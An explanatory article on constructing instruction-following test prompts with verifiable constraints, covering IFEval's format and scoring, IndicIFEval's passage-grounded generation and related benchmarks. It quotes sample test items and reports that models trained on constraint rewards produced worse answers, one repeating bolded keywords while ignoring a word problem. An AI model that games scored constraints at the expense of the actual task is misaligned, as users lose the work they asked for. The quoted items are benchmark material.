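# Using language models to write test prompts with verifiable constraints, and filtering those prompts for safety

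## Verifiable constraints and the prompts that carry them

Instruction following is a language model's ability to do what a user asks, in the way the user asks for it. Researchers measure it with sets of test prompts. In one widely used kind of test, every prompt contains at least one verifiable constraint, which is a requirement that a short program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. Language models now write many of these prompts, often starting from a passage of existing text. This makes new prompts easy to produce, but the people who build the tests have to check that each prompt makes sense, that the program correctly checks the requirement in the prompt, and that nothing harmful has carried over from the source text.

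The standard test of this kind is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) presented in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. One of its prompts asks what happened when the Tang dynasty ruled China, and requires the answer to use "war" at least eight times and "peace" at least ten times. If a model's answer uses "war" nine times and "peace" seven times, the scoring program counts both words and records a pass on the first constraint and a failure on the second. Because the model missed one constraint, it fails the prompt as a whole.

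The question about the dynasty is the request, the part of the prompt that states the task. The two word counts are the prompt's constraints, both of the keyword-frequency type. A checker is a program that determines whether a response meets a constraint. A generator is a model that writes test prompts, and the tested model is the one that answers them and receives a score.

### The parts of a test item

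IFEval stores each item as four fields, which are defined in its description on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models. The Tang dynasty item has the following values in those fields.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| key | 1203, a number that identifies the item |
| prompt | the full text, request and constraints together |
| instruction_id_list | keywords:frequency, keywords:frequency |
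| kwargs | for the first identifier: "war", "at least", 8; for the second: "peace", "at least", 10 |

The identifier selects the checking code, and the values in the last field determine what that code counts. The checker never parses the English sentence about war and peace, so somebody has to translate the wording of each prompt into values, and the translation is not always literal. In a second copy of the data on Hugging Face, a prompt that allows at most 150 words has the stored values "less than" and 151. Another prompt asks for at least four hashtags but has the identifier for letter frequency, presumably with the hash sign in place of a letter. The format doesn't force the text and the values to agree, and some of IFEval's items later needed correction.

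Checkers also contain small decisions that the prompt doesn't state. Google Research (2024) published unit tests alongside the checkers, and one of them ignores capitalization, counting "keyword, Keyword, KEYWORD" as three uses of the same word. The tests compare a count with its target using only "less than" and "at least", so a demand for exactly three uses would need two entries, one for at least 3 and one for less than 4. The checker for forbidden words matches only whole words, so a text that contains "Generative" and "Transformer" passes a ban on "gene" and "transform".

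### Twenty-five constraints and the case for programs

IFEval has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint. Zhou and colleagues picked the types because they were easy to check or common in real use.

| Group | Types of constraint |
|---|---|
| Keywords | include given words; use a word a stated number of times; avoid given words; use a letter a stated number of times |
| Language | answer entirely in a given language |
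| Length | number of paragraphs; number of words; number of sentences; number of paragraphs plus the first word of one of them |
| Detectable content | a postscript; a minimum number of placeholders in square brackets |
| Detectable format | an exact number of bullet points; a title in double angle brackets; an answer from a fixed list; a minimum number of highlighted passages; labelled sections; JSON, a structured data format |
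| Combination | repeat the request before answering; give two responses with six asterisks between them |
| Letter case | all capitals; all lowercase; a limit on the number of words in capitals |
| Start and end | an exact closing phrase; quotation marks around the whole response |
| Punctuation | no commas |

The argument for checking responses with programs starts with the weaknesses of human and model judges. Human raters are slow and expensive, and a second group may not reach the same verdicts as the first. A language model can judge instead, but then the score depends on how good the judge is. Many ordinary instructions also lack a clear standard. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an instruction to write in a funny tone, where two careful readers can disagree about whether a response complied. Checking a word count leaves far less room for disagreement and gives the same result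 every time.

The drawback is that the score covers very little. A reply consisting only of "war" eight times and "peace" ten times would pass the Tang dynasty prompt. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who extended IFEval in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, acknowledge that neither the original nor their extension assesses whether a response carries out the task. They argue that a model has to meet the constraints to follow the prompt at all. That is true, but a response can meet the constraints without carrying out the task, so a failure is more informative than a pass.

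### Four accuracy scores

IFEval reports prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy, each under two standards of strictness, for a total of four scores. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the response met every constraint. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of constraints met across all prompts. IFEval prompts have one to three constraints each, so prompt-level accuracy is usually lower. For example, if a model meets each constraint 90% of the time and its failures are independent, it will meet both constraints of a two-constraint prompt 81% of the time.

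Strict scoring runs the checker on the response as written. This sometimes fails a response that a person would accept. Zhou and colleagues describe a prompt that requires an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake". A model that puts the last sentence in bold adds asterisks around it, and a plain text comparison no longer finds the phrase. Loose scoring tries to forgive such things with three edits:

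- remove the asterisks that mark bold and italic text
- remove the first line, which is often an introduction such as "Sure, here it is:"
- remove the last line, which is often a sign-off.

Each of the three edits can be applied or skipped, so every response has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, including the original. We write check(r, c) for the checker's verdict on response r and constraint c. Loose scoring passes the pair if check(t(r), c) passes for at least one of the eight transformations t.

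Another IFEval item asks for a social media post about the hajj pilgrimage, all in lowercase, with the word "story" at least twice. Suppose the response has three lines. The first is "Sure, here is a story for your students:", the second is "every hajj begins long before the journey." and the third is "each pilgrim comes home with a story to tell." The response has no asterisks, so the eight versions reduce to four different texts.

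| Version of the response | All lowercase | "story" at least twice |
|---|---|---|
| As written | fail | pass |
| First line removed | pass | fail |
| Last line removed | fail | fail |
| First and last lines removed | pass | fail |

Strict scoring uses only the top row. The capital S in "Sure" breaks the lowercase rule, so the model meets one of the two constraints and fails the prompt. Loose scoring passes both constraints, and therefore the prompt, even though no single version of the text satisfies both. The scoring code from Google Research (2024) checks the eight versions separately for each constraint, so the lowercase rule can pass on a version without the first line and the keyword count on one that still has it.

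Zhou and colleagues warn of a simpler false positive, in which a response that breaks a length limit passes because loose scoring removes its first line. They recommend loose scores as a complement to strict ones. Loose scores were modestly higher for the two models they tested in 2023. At prompt level, OpenAI's GPT-4 rose from 76.89% to 79.30% and Google's PaLM 2 S from 43.07% to 46.95%. At instruction level, GPT-4 rose from 83.57% to 85.37% and PaLM 2 S from 55.76% to 59.11%. Later papers differ in which of the four scores they report, and that alone can produce a gap of two or three points between papers.

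### How Zhou and colleagues wrote the prompts

Zhou and colleagues identify two problems with making test prompts by simply adding constraints to the end of a request such as "write an essay". First, randomly chosen constraints can conflict, as when one requires five paragraphs and another requires fewer than 20 words. No model could write a sensible essay under both, so a failure would show nothing about the model. Second, if every prompt expresses a constraint in the same words, a high score may mean only that the model handles that wording well.

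Their procedure keeps the random combination but adds three rounds of repair. Two use few-shot prompting, which means giving a language model a few worked examples and having it continue the pattern.

1. They produced a set of base requests and appended one to three randomly chosen constraints to each.
2. They used few-shot prompting to find illogical combinations, and removed them.
3. They used few-shot prompting again to rephrase each remaining prompt.
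4. They read the rephrased prompts one by one and edited them by hand.

Because of the rephrasing, the finished prompts word the same constraint in different ways. One prompt bans capital letters with "no capital letters are allowed", and another with "not a single letter in your entire response is capitalized whatsoever". The numbers also vary, with one prompt requiring a word to appear "at least twice" and another "10 or more times".

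The filtering is harder to assess because the paper doesn't report how many prompts each step removed. Some strange combinations survived. One prompt asks for a logic quiz about a chesterfield in which the letter t may appear at most once, so naming the subject once uses up the allowance. The prompt can just barely be satisfied, but it is hard to imagine anyone wanting the result. Choosing constraints at random tends to produce such combinations because the choice doesn't depend on the request. Hand editing can catch the worst cases in a set of 541 prompts, but it takes far more work when the set runs to many thousands or to a dozen languages.

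### Why researchers still generate new prompts

One reason is that the strongest models already score close to 100% on the old ones. Dong and colleagues measured OpenAI's GPT-5 at 95.9% prompt-level strict accuracy on a corrected copy of IFEval. GPT-4 had reached 76.89% on the same metric two years earlier. *IndicIFEval* (Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports loose scores of 96.3% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 95.0% for GPT-5 on 321 English prompts taken from IFEval, some of them adapted. The gap between the two models is four prompts, which is too small to rank them.

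Dong and colleagues made the test harder by generating nine variants of each prompt. Some variants reword the original, some add a compatible constraint, and others change a number or the task. A model succeeds on an item only if it passes the original and all nine variants. GPT-5's score fell to 78.4% under this rule. Requiring ten passes can lower a score even without memorisation. A model that passed each of ten unrelated prompts 95.9% of the time would pass all ten only about 66% of the time, so the fall alone doesn't show that GPT-5 had memorised the originals. The variants leave room to measure improvement among strong models, and they reveal inconsistency that a single prompt per item cannot.

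Memorisation remains a reasonable worry on other grounds. Zhou and colleagues printed all their prompts in the paper and released them with the code, so the training data of any model trained on web text since November 2023 may include them. Dong and colleagues mention possible overfitting to the test cases but do not measure it. Fresh prompts deal with memorised wording, but they help less if developers have trained a model on the same 25 types of constraint. A test needs new types to address that. One item from the newer test IFBench, reproduced in the documentation of the evaluation toolkit EvalScope, has a single constraint that requires five keywords to appear one, two, three, five and seven times respectively.

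English prompts often stop working in other languages. A rule about capital letters is meaningless in a script that has none. Translation can also break a constraint in ways that are easy to miss. Jayakumar and colleagues found that an IFEval prompt requiring both "mom" and "mother" came out in Hindi with the same word twice. Instructions to begin a response with a particular word, which are easy to follow in English, often clash with the word order of Indian languages. Jayakumar and colleagues also cite Marco-Bench-MIF, a 2025 test in 30 languages, which found that machine-translated prompts understated models' accuracy by 7–22% compared with prompts adapted to the local language.

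IndicIFEval tries to do better for 14 languages of the Indian subcontinent, with around 800 prompts in each. Its translated half, IndicIFEval-Trans, starts from 490 of the 541 IFEval prompts. The team replaced some American references with Indian ones (the President of the USA became the Prime Minister of India), ran the prompts through a translation model and had native speakers check the results. For the grounded half, IndicIFEval-Ground, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro writes each new prompt from a passage of real text in the target language that already satisfies the constraint. This half uses only six types of constraint, including keyword frequency, which the team chose because they had caused the most trouble in translation.

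## Choosing the constraint and the seed text

A keyword-frequency constraint needs a word and a number before the generator can write a prompt. These values can come from a list or a range, without reference to any text, or from a passage that already meets a constraint of the right type. IndicIFEval-Ground copies its values from passages, and each passage also serves as the seed text, which gives the generator a theme.

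Even a small change to the number in a constraint can change a model's results. Dong and colleagues made templates from 48 IFEval prompts with a word limit. They filled in every multiple of ten from 50 to 800 words, under three wordings ("at least", "at most" and "around"), which made 10,944 prompts. The results of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, fluctuated from one value to the next. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many responses fail. Any response that meets the first limit also meets the second, so those failures came from the model's inconsistency rather than a harder task.

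Models can also do worse on values outside the range they were trained on. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained models to meet constraints and varied the range of numbers in those constraints. Models trained on values outside the test's range, for example 20 to 40 sentences when the test asked for 1 to 20, consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's own range. Training on a wider range that included the test's values worked about as well as training on the test's own range, and often better.

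### How IndicIFEval-Ground mines its constraints

Jayakumar and colleagues kept six types of constraint: include a keyword, avoid a keyword, use a keyword a set number of times, write a set number of paragraphs, write a set number of sentences, and begin with a given word. In translation, a keyword often becomes a word that nobody would use in that setting, and five English sentences may not become five Tamil sentences.

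They looked for replacements in Sangraha, a corpus of text in 22 Indian languages that Khan, Mehta and colleagues (2024) describe in *IndicLLMSuite*. They used only its verified part, which a program collected from websites that volunteers had already reviewed.

1. Rank the words of each language by TF-IDF, a measure of how distinctive a word is, and keep about 30 as keywords.
2. Loop over the possible constraints and search for passages that already meet them, such as a passage with five sentences or one that contains a keyword twice. Counts of a keyword stop at five.
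3. Keep roughly 300 to 500 passages per language, each with the constraint it meets.
4. Give the generator the passage, the constraint and a randomly chosen task, in a fixed template.

With 30 keywords and counts from one to five, there are 150 combinations of word and number to search for in each language. Capping the count at five keeps the search short and the demands modest. It also excludes from this half of the test the higher counts found in IFEval, such as the ten uses of "peace" required by the Tang dynasty prompt.

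TF-IDF stands for term frequency–inverse document frequency. Let tf(w, d) be the number of times word w occurs in document d, N the number of documents, and df(w) the number of documents that contain w. The simplest version of the formula is

tf-idf(w, d) = tf(w, d) × ln(N / df(w)).

The logarithm is zero for a word that occurs in every document and grows as the word gets rarer. To rank the words of a whole corpus, one can add up each word's scores over all the documents. Take a corpus of three very short ones:

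- A: the river rose and the bridge closed
- B: the citizenship bill passed and the citizenship protest grew
- C: the bridge reopened and the market grew

| Word | Uses in A, B, C | Documents with the word | ln(N / df) | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| citizenship | 0, 2, 0 | 1 | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| river, rose, closed, bill, passed, protest, reopened, market | one use each | 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 each |
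| bridge | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| grew | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| and | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 2, 2, 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

"The" is the most frequent word and scores nothing. "Citizenship" comes first because one document repeats it and the other two lack it.

Jayakumar and colleagues wanted keywords that resemble the ones real people might ask for. TF-IDF measures how well a word sets some documents apart from the rest, so it doesn't always pick such keywords. For example, one of their Odia prompts is for a technical account of a provincial revenue board founded in 1948, in which the word for "remained" must appear exactly twice, a requirement that a real user seems unlikely to have.

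A program can turn a passage into a constraint by filling in a simple template. Suppose the search for "bridge" with a count of two returns this passage: "The bridge reopened on Monday. Engineers had closed the bridge after the flood." The program inserts the word and the number to produce "bridge should appear 2 time(s)", and the generator might then write a prompt for a short public notice about the reopening that uses "bridge" twice. The same passage could instead provide a constraint of two sentences or one paragraph.

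Two of the Assamese items have the word for "citizenship" as their keyword. One prompt asks for a short report on protests against a bill, with the word appearing twice. The other asks for a short report on a 36-hour hunger strike against India's Citizenship (Amendment) Act, with the word appearing exactly four times.

### What an existing passage proves

The argument for mining values this way goes back at least to Yao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *COLLIE*, a framework for building constrained writing tasks. They point out that an invented value may allow no acceptable answer, as with a two-word sentence that begins with "The", or only answers that no one would write, as with a sentence of 1,928 words. A value taken from real text avoids both problems, because somebody has already written a text that fits.

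In COLLIE, a researcher uses a small grammar of counts and positions to write a constraint with blanks, such as "a sentence with x words, the third of which is y". A program then cuts documents into sentences, paragraphs or longer passages and fills the blanks from each piece. Yao and colleagues did this for 13 constraint structures, with 300 documents each from Wikipedia, a news collection and Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. For each structure and source, they kept up to 100 sets of values, read five of them, and fixed their filters when they saw a systematic fault. The result was 2,080 items.

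Mining real text for constraints has limits. Most paragraphs have close to the average number of sentences, so real text supplies only a handful of different values for sentence count. Word bans can't be mined the same way, because almost every passage lacks almost every word. Yao and colleagues instead chose the banned words from a short list of common ones ("the", "and", "of").

COLLIE's guarantee is strong because its prompts contain only the constraint. If the prompt is "generate a sentence with exactly 82 characters", the original 82-character sentence is a complete and correct answer. IndicIFEval-Ground adds a theme and a task drawn at random from a list of sixteen, which includes a poem, an email, a screenplay, a speech and a technical report. The original passage proves that some text on the theme can meet the constraint, but not that a poem or an email on the theme could do so naturally.

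Counts of five or less are rarely impossible to meet, but they can still be a poor fit for the task. A news report repeats "citizenship" four times because it has to keep referring to the law. A short poem could include the word four times too, but it has no such reason to. The count is then arbitrary, which is the problem that mining was supposed to fix.

The generator can add a difficulty that the seed passage never had. In one Kannada prompt, the tested model must write a conversation in a Bangalore municipal office about a permit for a new house, without using the word for "building". The official must also stress that a new rule bans that same word from official communication, so the model has to convey the ban without using the word. It can do this with a paraphrase, but no passage in the corpus required one.

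The method works well when the task suits the passage. One Malayalam prompt asks for an essay, written as a newspaper feature, on conflict between people and wild animals in the Kozhikode district, with "Kozhikode:" as the first word. News reports often open with a place name and a colon, so the constraint reads like an ordinary editorial rule. It also avoids the word-order problem that spoils many translated first-word constraints, because the opening comes from a Malayalam text.

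### Writing the request backwards from the text

One established way to make training data is to start with an answer and generate a request that would have produced it. This is called back-translation, after the machine translation technique of translating text in the target language back into the source language to get more sentence pairs. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to instructions in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*. They trained a model on human-written pairs to predict the instruction from the response, then ran it on passages from the web. Many of the resulting pairs were poor. According to *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024), Li, Yu and colleagues had another model score each pair from 1 to 5 and kept only those with a 5, and this step was critical to the gains.

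A good passage may need rewriting before it is a good answer. In *REInstruct* (2024), a model writes an instruction that all or part of a passage can answer. ChatGPT then rewrites the passage as a direct reply, without revealing that it had a source.

The prompt template in *HSS-Synth* (2026) ties the request to the source much more closely. It has the model write an instruction that specifies the original's domain, genre, main argument, key points and approximate length, without hinting that an original exists. This preserves the guarantee, since the source text itself would satisfy the request. IndicIFEval-Ground could get most of the same benefit by matching the task to the passage, but it would then have far fewer poems and screenplays, and Jayakumar and colleagues added the random tasks to make the prompts more varied.

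Another option is to keep an existing request and derive only the constraints from its response. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models*, started from existing pairs of instruction and response and listed constraints that the response already met. Scripts generated six types of constraint. For length, a script counted the words and picked a random range around the count. For keywords, it picked words from the response. A language model proposed other kinds of constraint, checked them against the response and discarded those it didn't meet. Because the response already answered the request, it provided proof, which IndicIFEval-Ground lacks, that one text could satisfy both the request and the constraints.

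Qi and colleagues also tested the usual order, in which the constraints are chosen before the response is written. They had a Llama model answer 100 instructions from IFEval and another test, with and without their constraints. GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave full marks for engagement, clarity, fluency and coherence less often to the responses written with constraints. This fits the idea that constraints chosen without regard to the response make the writing worse, although the test doesn't separate badly chosen constraints from constraints in general. Working backwards from responses also has a drawback, because the constraints can only be as varied as the responses. Qi and colleagues found that their models did poorly on instructions about style, and suspect that the responses they started from varied too little in style.

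### How a corpus can bring in politics

The Assamese prompts about citizenship probably reflect, at least partly, where the text came from. *IndicLLMSuite* built on earlier searches for websites in Indian languages, which relied heavily on news sites. *Towards Leaving No Indic Language Behind* (2022) used news articles as the primary source for its corpus. *IndicLLMSuite* reused the approach but added sites on culture, food, health and travel, all the Indian government's websites, and many PDF documents. The Assamese PDFs contain 163 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), compared with 129 million from web pages, so news sites can't account for everything.

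Volunteers rejected websites that contained adult content, gambling, general toxicity or obviously machine-translated text. A respectable newspaper passes all these checks, even when it reports on bitter disputes.

TF-IDF then gives high scores to words from such disputes. A controversy produces a run of articles that repeat one word, while articles on other subjects don't contain it, so both factors in the formula are high. This is why "citizenship" scored highest in the toy corpus. Once a word is on the list of 30, the search returns passages on whatever subject the word is associated with. If every passage came from a keyword search, each keyword would account for 10 to 17 of the 300 to 500 passages, or about one in thirty. A few political keywords could therefore affect a noticeable share of a language's prompts. It is unclear how often this happened, and the prompt after the two on citizenship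 is about the benefits of organic farming.

The generator's template has an instruction for controversial passages, but it applies only after the ranking has steered the search towards them. Changing the corpus or removing words from the keyword list would take effect earlier. Some evidence suggests that changing the corpus would do little harm to the measurement. Yao and colleagues found that models did about equally well on a given constraint structure whether its values came from Wikipedia, news or old books. Their prompts took only words and numbers from the source, not themes, so the finding covers constraint values but not seed texts. The models they tested also date from 2023.

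### Constraints from a grammar

*LexInstructEval* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) builds each constraint from three parts instead of searching for passages. The Procedure locates a piece of the response, the Relation is the type of comparison, and the Value is what that piece is compared with.

| Wording | Procedure | Relation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The response must contain exactly 5 sentences. | count the sentences in the answer | = | 5 |
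| The last sentence of the second paragraph must contain "river". | take paragraph 2, then its last sentence | contain | "river" |

The Procedure can work down through paragraphs, lines, bullet points, sentences, words and single characters. It can select one element, everything before or after it, or a count. This allows much finer constraints than IFEval's 25 types. A program rejects combinations that make no sense, allowing "greater than" only after a count and "starts with" only when the Procedure has selected text. It also removes roundabout versions, such as "the content before sentence 5 starts with X", which means the same as "sentence 1 starts with X".

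A template turns the same three parts into the English sentence, and the checker uses them to determine what to test. Nobody has to convert a finished prompt into stored values, a step that caused some of IFEval's errors. Ren and colleagues took initial ideas from Infinity-Instruct, an existing set of instructions, and produced 1,243 prompts in English and 1,232 in Chinese. They built the two sets separately, so neither has the faults of a translation.

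The grammar can check that a rule is well formed, but not that any sensible text would have a reason to put "river" in that particular sentence. Ren and colleagues leave that judgment to a language model and human reviewers at the end. With templates, a model may also do well because it has learned the stock wording, a problem that Zhou and colleagues had tried to remove by rephrasing.

### Constraints added to real requests

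For IFBench, Pyatkin and colleagues instead took requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They used requests that weren't in the public release, so that models were less likely to have trained on them. They then added 58 new types of constraint. They collected some by asking users of language models what they had tried, and wrote others to cover particular skills, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. The numbers and words in the constraints come from fixed ranges of options. Annotators checked every pairing of request and constraint, because a constraint about code doesn't suit a request for a summary. The test has 300 prompts.

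The requests are varied and odd in ways that a generator would have difficulty producing. The five-keyword item in EvalScope's documentation starts from a user's long question about what the world's smartest man should do when surrounded by corruption and greed. It adds a constraint the user didn't ask for, which is that the response must use the words "kaleidoscope", "nebula", "whisper", "labyrinth" and "paradox" a total of 18 times. None of these words has any evident connection with the question.

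Pyatkin and colleagues concede that their constraints may seem "unnatural or contrived". In their example of a constraint working against a request, the user wants a one-sentence summary, but each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. The best summary almost certainly breaks that rule. They checked samples by hand to remove cases where a model could satisfy the request or the constraint but not both, but a pairing can pass that check and still force a bad answer.

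Pyatkin and colleagues trained models on such pairings, rewarding them for every constraint they met. The models got better at meeting constraints, but when GPT-4.1 judged how well responses answered the request with the constraint left out, it preferred those from the models before this training. The most extreme example was a word problem about the best price for flowers in a shop, with constraints that asked for at least 972 words, six highlighted passages and five keywords, among them "shoulder" and "interview". The trained model's answer didn't mention the flowers and repeatedly listed the five keywords in bold.

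## Writing the instructions for the generator

For IndicIFEval-Ground, Jayakumar and colleagues give the generator its passage, constraint and task in a template, a fixed block of English text with slots for the parts that change. Four templates cover the six constraint types and differ only in the line containing the constraint. The code for the whole pipeline is in their public repository.

### The template for keyword frequency

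The keyword-frequency template has five slots: language, task, keyword, number and seed text. The rest is the same for every item. Jayakumar and colleagues don't explain each line, but most of their purposes are easy to guess.

| Part of the template | Contents | Likely failure without it |
|---|---|---|
| Role | the generator is an "expert prompt engineer" who writes for IFEval in a given language | the generator does the task itself, or writes in English |
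| Task | one of sixteen task types, under the label "Strict Requirement" | news passages lead only to news reports |
| Constraint | the keyword and number, as in "bridge should appear 2 time(s)" | the generator picks its own word or number |
| Seed text | the passage, as an example "for grounding/theme" | the prompts are generic and have no local content |
| Output | JSON with two fields, "instruction" and "constraint", and no commentary | a remark such as "Here is your prompt" ends up in the test |
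| Natural integration | the constraint must be "woven seamlessly and logically" into the prompt | the constraint sits in a separate sentence at the end |
| Clear task | the task must be "clear and achievable" | the request is vague or impossible |
| Creative context | the setting should make the constraint "purposeful rather than arbitrary" | the prompt gives no reason for the constraint |
| No meta-language | the prompt must not mention "LLM", "AI", "test", "evaluation" or "IFEval" | the prompt reveals its purpose |

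A last line tells the generator what to do with an unsafe or controversial passage.

The first failure in the table is that a model given a passage and the word "summarize" may just write the summary. This happened in the translated half of Jayakumar and colleagues' test, where the translation model sometimes carried out a task such as summarizing instead of translating the prompt.

The template includes the constraint line twice, once as input and once in the output form, where the keyword and number are already filled in, so the generator only has to copy it. A program can then compare the copy with the original, and a reviewer can read the prompt and the constraint side by side. The checker doesn't need to get its values from the generator. The 297 Hindi records in Thanmay's *IFEval-sangraha-1*, which apparently come from the same pipeline, store the keyword and the number in separate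 fields from the generated instruction. If the generator garbles the number in the prompt, the stored number is still the one that the program found in the passage.

The constraint line doesn't include the word "exactly", so "should appear 2 time(s)" could mean exactly two uses or at least two. The generator is inconsistent about adding the word. In the two Assamese prompts about citizenship, it wrote "exactly" in the one that asks for four uses but not in the one that asks for two.

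Dong and colleagues list four properties of a good test item: the prompt's intent is clear, code can verify the constraint, the stored values match the prompt, and a capable model can meet every demand. The IndicIFEval template includes instructions for clear intent and for demands a capable model can meet. It doesn't explain how the checker counts keywords, so the generator has no information on whether an inflected form counts as a use. This omission matters in languages where nouns take many endings.

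The instructions ban meta-language because the role line describes the task as writing for a benchmark, which might lead the generator to begin a prompt with "To test how well you follow instructions". No ordinary user would write that, and it reveals to the tested model what the score depends on. Taken literally, the ban also rules out innocent uses of the same words, which makes passages about blood tests or AI policy awkward to use.

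Markers in the template show where the input passage begins and ends. They presumably help the generator treat the passage as material, even if it contains a command. The template has a small error, because the end marker appears twice and the passage comes after the first one.

The instruction to weave in the constraint seems to have had little effect on keyword-frequency constraints. Jayakumar and colleagues show three prompts of this type in full, two in Assamese and one in Odia. All three put the constraint in a separate last sentence, and none explains why the keyword should appear that number of times. The generator did better with some other constraints. The Malayalam prompt justifies its required first word by citing the conventions of a newspaper feature. An Urdu prompt asks for a one-sentence research question about the independence activist Ashfaqulla Khan, and most people would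 write a question in one sentence anyway. The request for a purposeful setting probably also explains the invented rule against the word "building" in the Kannada prompt.

These examples are too few to estimate a rate, but the pattern makes sense. People have ordinary reasons to want one sentence or a particular opening, but few obvious reasons to want a word used exactly four times.

### The sixteen task types

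Jayakumar and colleagues based their list of sixteen task types on UltraChat, a 2023 collection of model-written conversations for training chatbots. The types are news article, article or blog post, essay, poem, creative story, dialogue, screenplay, speech or presentation, step-by-step instructions, social media post, technical report, question generation, email, summary, formal rewrite and informal rewrite.

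The program picks one at random for each passage. With six types of constraint, there are 96 combinations of constraint and task. If the draws were even, the 300 to 500 passages in a language would give three to five prompts per combination. This spreads the prompts widely but leaves too few per combination to show whether, for example, models miss keyword counts more often in poems than in emails.

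Some tasks, such as summarizing or rewriting, work only if the finished prompt includes the seed text. A poem or a speech can simply take its theme from the passage. In one Gujarati prompt, the tested model plays a content editor at a news website and receives a draft about a viral video featuring a food seller and a cobbler. The prompt includes the whole draft, which is repetitive and badly organized, and the editor must turn it into one coherent, formal paragraph. The one-paragraph constraint fits well because the draft's faults are a good reason for it.

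The template makes these tasks a little harder to get right because it introduces the passage as a theme. A generator that follows this literally might write "summarize the passage below" and leave out the passage. Jayakumar and colleagues had their reviewers check whether each prompt needed an outside paragraph.

Including the seed text also changes what the constraint measures. If the task is a formal rewrite and the passage already has the keyword three times, a model can tidy the sentences, leave the keyword where it is and pass without counting anything. A summary can make the constraint harder, because four uses of a word that would be normal in a long news report may be clumsy in two sentences. In a test that mixes these tasks, the same keyword count therefore varies widely in difficulty.

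### From a passage to a finished item

Here is an example in English, made up for illustration. Suppose the search for "ferry" with a count of three returns this passage:

"The morning and evening ferries will not run on Thursday while engineers repair the pier. The noon ferry will leave from the fishing harbour."

The program fills the constraint slot with "ferry should appear 3 time(s)" and the random draw selects a social media post. The generator must then fill the instruction field. The table shows a weak attempt and a better one.

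| | Weak | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Write a social media post about changes to a ferry timetable. The word "ferry" should appear 3 time(s). | Write a short social media post for an island boat company about Thursday's timetable. The morning and evening sailings are off because of repairs to the pier, and the noon sailing leaves from the fishing harbour. Passengers skim these posts for their own sailing, so name each one in full, as in "the noon ferry", and use the word "ferry" exactly three times. |
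| Constraint | ferry should appear 3 time(s). | ferry should appear 3 time(s). |

In the weak version, the generator pasted the constraint onto the end, including the "time(s)", without connecting the number three to the post. It also left out the facts in the passage, so the tested model has to invent a timetable.

The better version asks for three uses because there are three sailings, and passengers have a reason to want each one named. The original passage repeats "ferry" for much the same reason, so the generator has kept both the count and the circumstances that produced it. The word "exactly" also makes clear that a fourth use is not allowed.

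A program finishes the item by giving it a key and storing the checker's values. In IFEval's format, these values are two keyword-frequency entries that together require exactly three uses of "ferry".

This response would pass: "No morning ferry or evening ferry this Thursday, as the pier is under repair. The noon ferry leaves from the fishing harbour." A more fluent writer might prefer "the morning and evening ferries", but that version fails because it uses "ferry" only once. The constraint is still a test because the model has to give up the shorter phrase to pass.

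The better prompt practically includes instructions for reaching three, while a model given the weak prompt has to keep count on its own. Someone testing whether models can count words might reasonably choose the weak version. The better version is closer to a request that a person might make, but it is longer and has more demands that no checker scores.

### Changing prompts that already exist

Dong and colleagues start from an existing IFEval item instead of writing prompts from scratch. They have a model write three new versions of it by each of three methods. One of their examples is a prompt for a blog post about sleeping well.

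| Method | Example | Values for the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Original | a blog post of at least 400 words on the best way to get a good night's sleep | "at least", 400 |
| Rephrasing | a blog-style article on the best strategies for sleeping well, still at least 400 words long | "at least", 400 |
| Added distractor | the original, plus a demand for plain text with a blank line between paragraphs | "at least", 400 |
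| Changed constraint or task | the original, with "around 450 words" as the length | "around", 450 |

When rephrasing, the model changes only the wording, so the stored values stay the same. A distractor is an additional constraint that the checker does not check. It must be compatible with the original constraints, because it is there to show whether the tested model still meets them when it has something else to attend to.

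In the third method, if the constraint has a number or a word that can change, the model changes it and updates the stored values. A demand for JSON has neither, so the model writes a different task that asks for JSON in another way, and the stored values stay the same. This method gives the model the most chances to make a mistake of the three, since it may have to change the text and the values together. Dong and colleagues check every new version with a validity checker before they accept it.

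Their results show how much each kind of change matters. The first column below gives the share of original prompts that a model passed. Each of the other columns gives the share for which the model also passed all three versions made by one method.

| Model | Original alone | With rephrasings | With distractors | With changed constraints or tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% |
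| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% |

All three models' scores fell least with rephrasing and most with distractors. Part of every drop comes from having to pass four prompts, but that part is the same for each method. The extra drop with distractors suggests that adding an unscored requirement can make a model miss a scored one.

The IndicIFEval template tells the generator to write an engaging, creative prompt. A generator that does so will add characters, settings and points to cover. In the Kannada prompt, the model has to portray a frustrated citizen and a tired official, explain that the online system is down, say that the application must be resubmitted manually and emphasize the new rule. All of these could act as distractors. If a model then uses the banned word, the failure may be due as much to the crowded prompt as to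 the ban.

These changes lower scores on some constraint types, including keyword frequency. Six strong models averaged 93.1% on keyword-frequency items, but only 68.0% when a model had to pass the original prompt and all nine variants. If failures on the ten prompts were independent, that second figure would be about 49%, so the failures cluster on certain items. For titles in double angle brackets, the score fell only from 99.1% to 96.0%. The wording around a constraint evidently matters more when the model has to keep count than when it has to add a title.

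### Building prompts from parts

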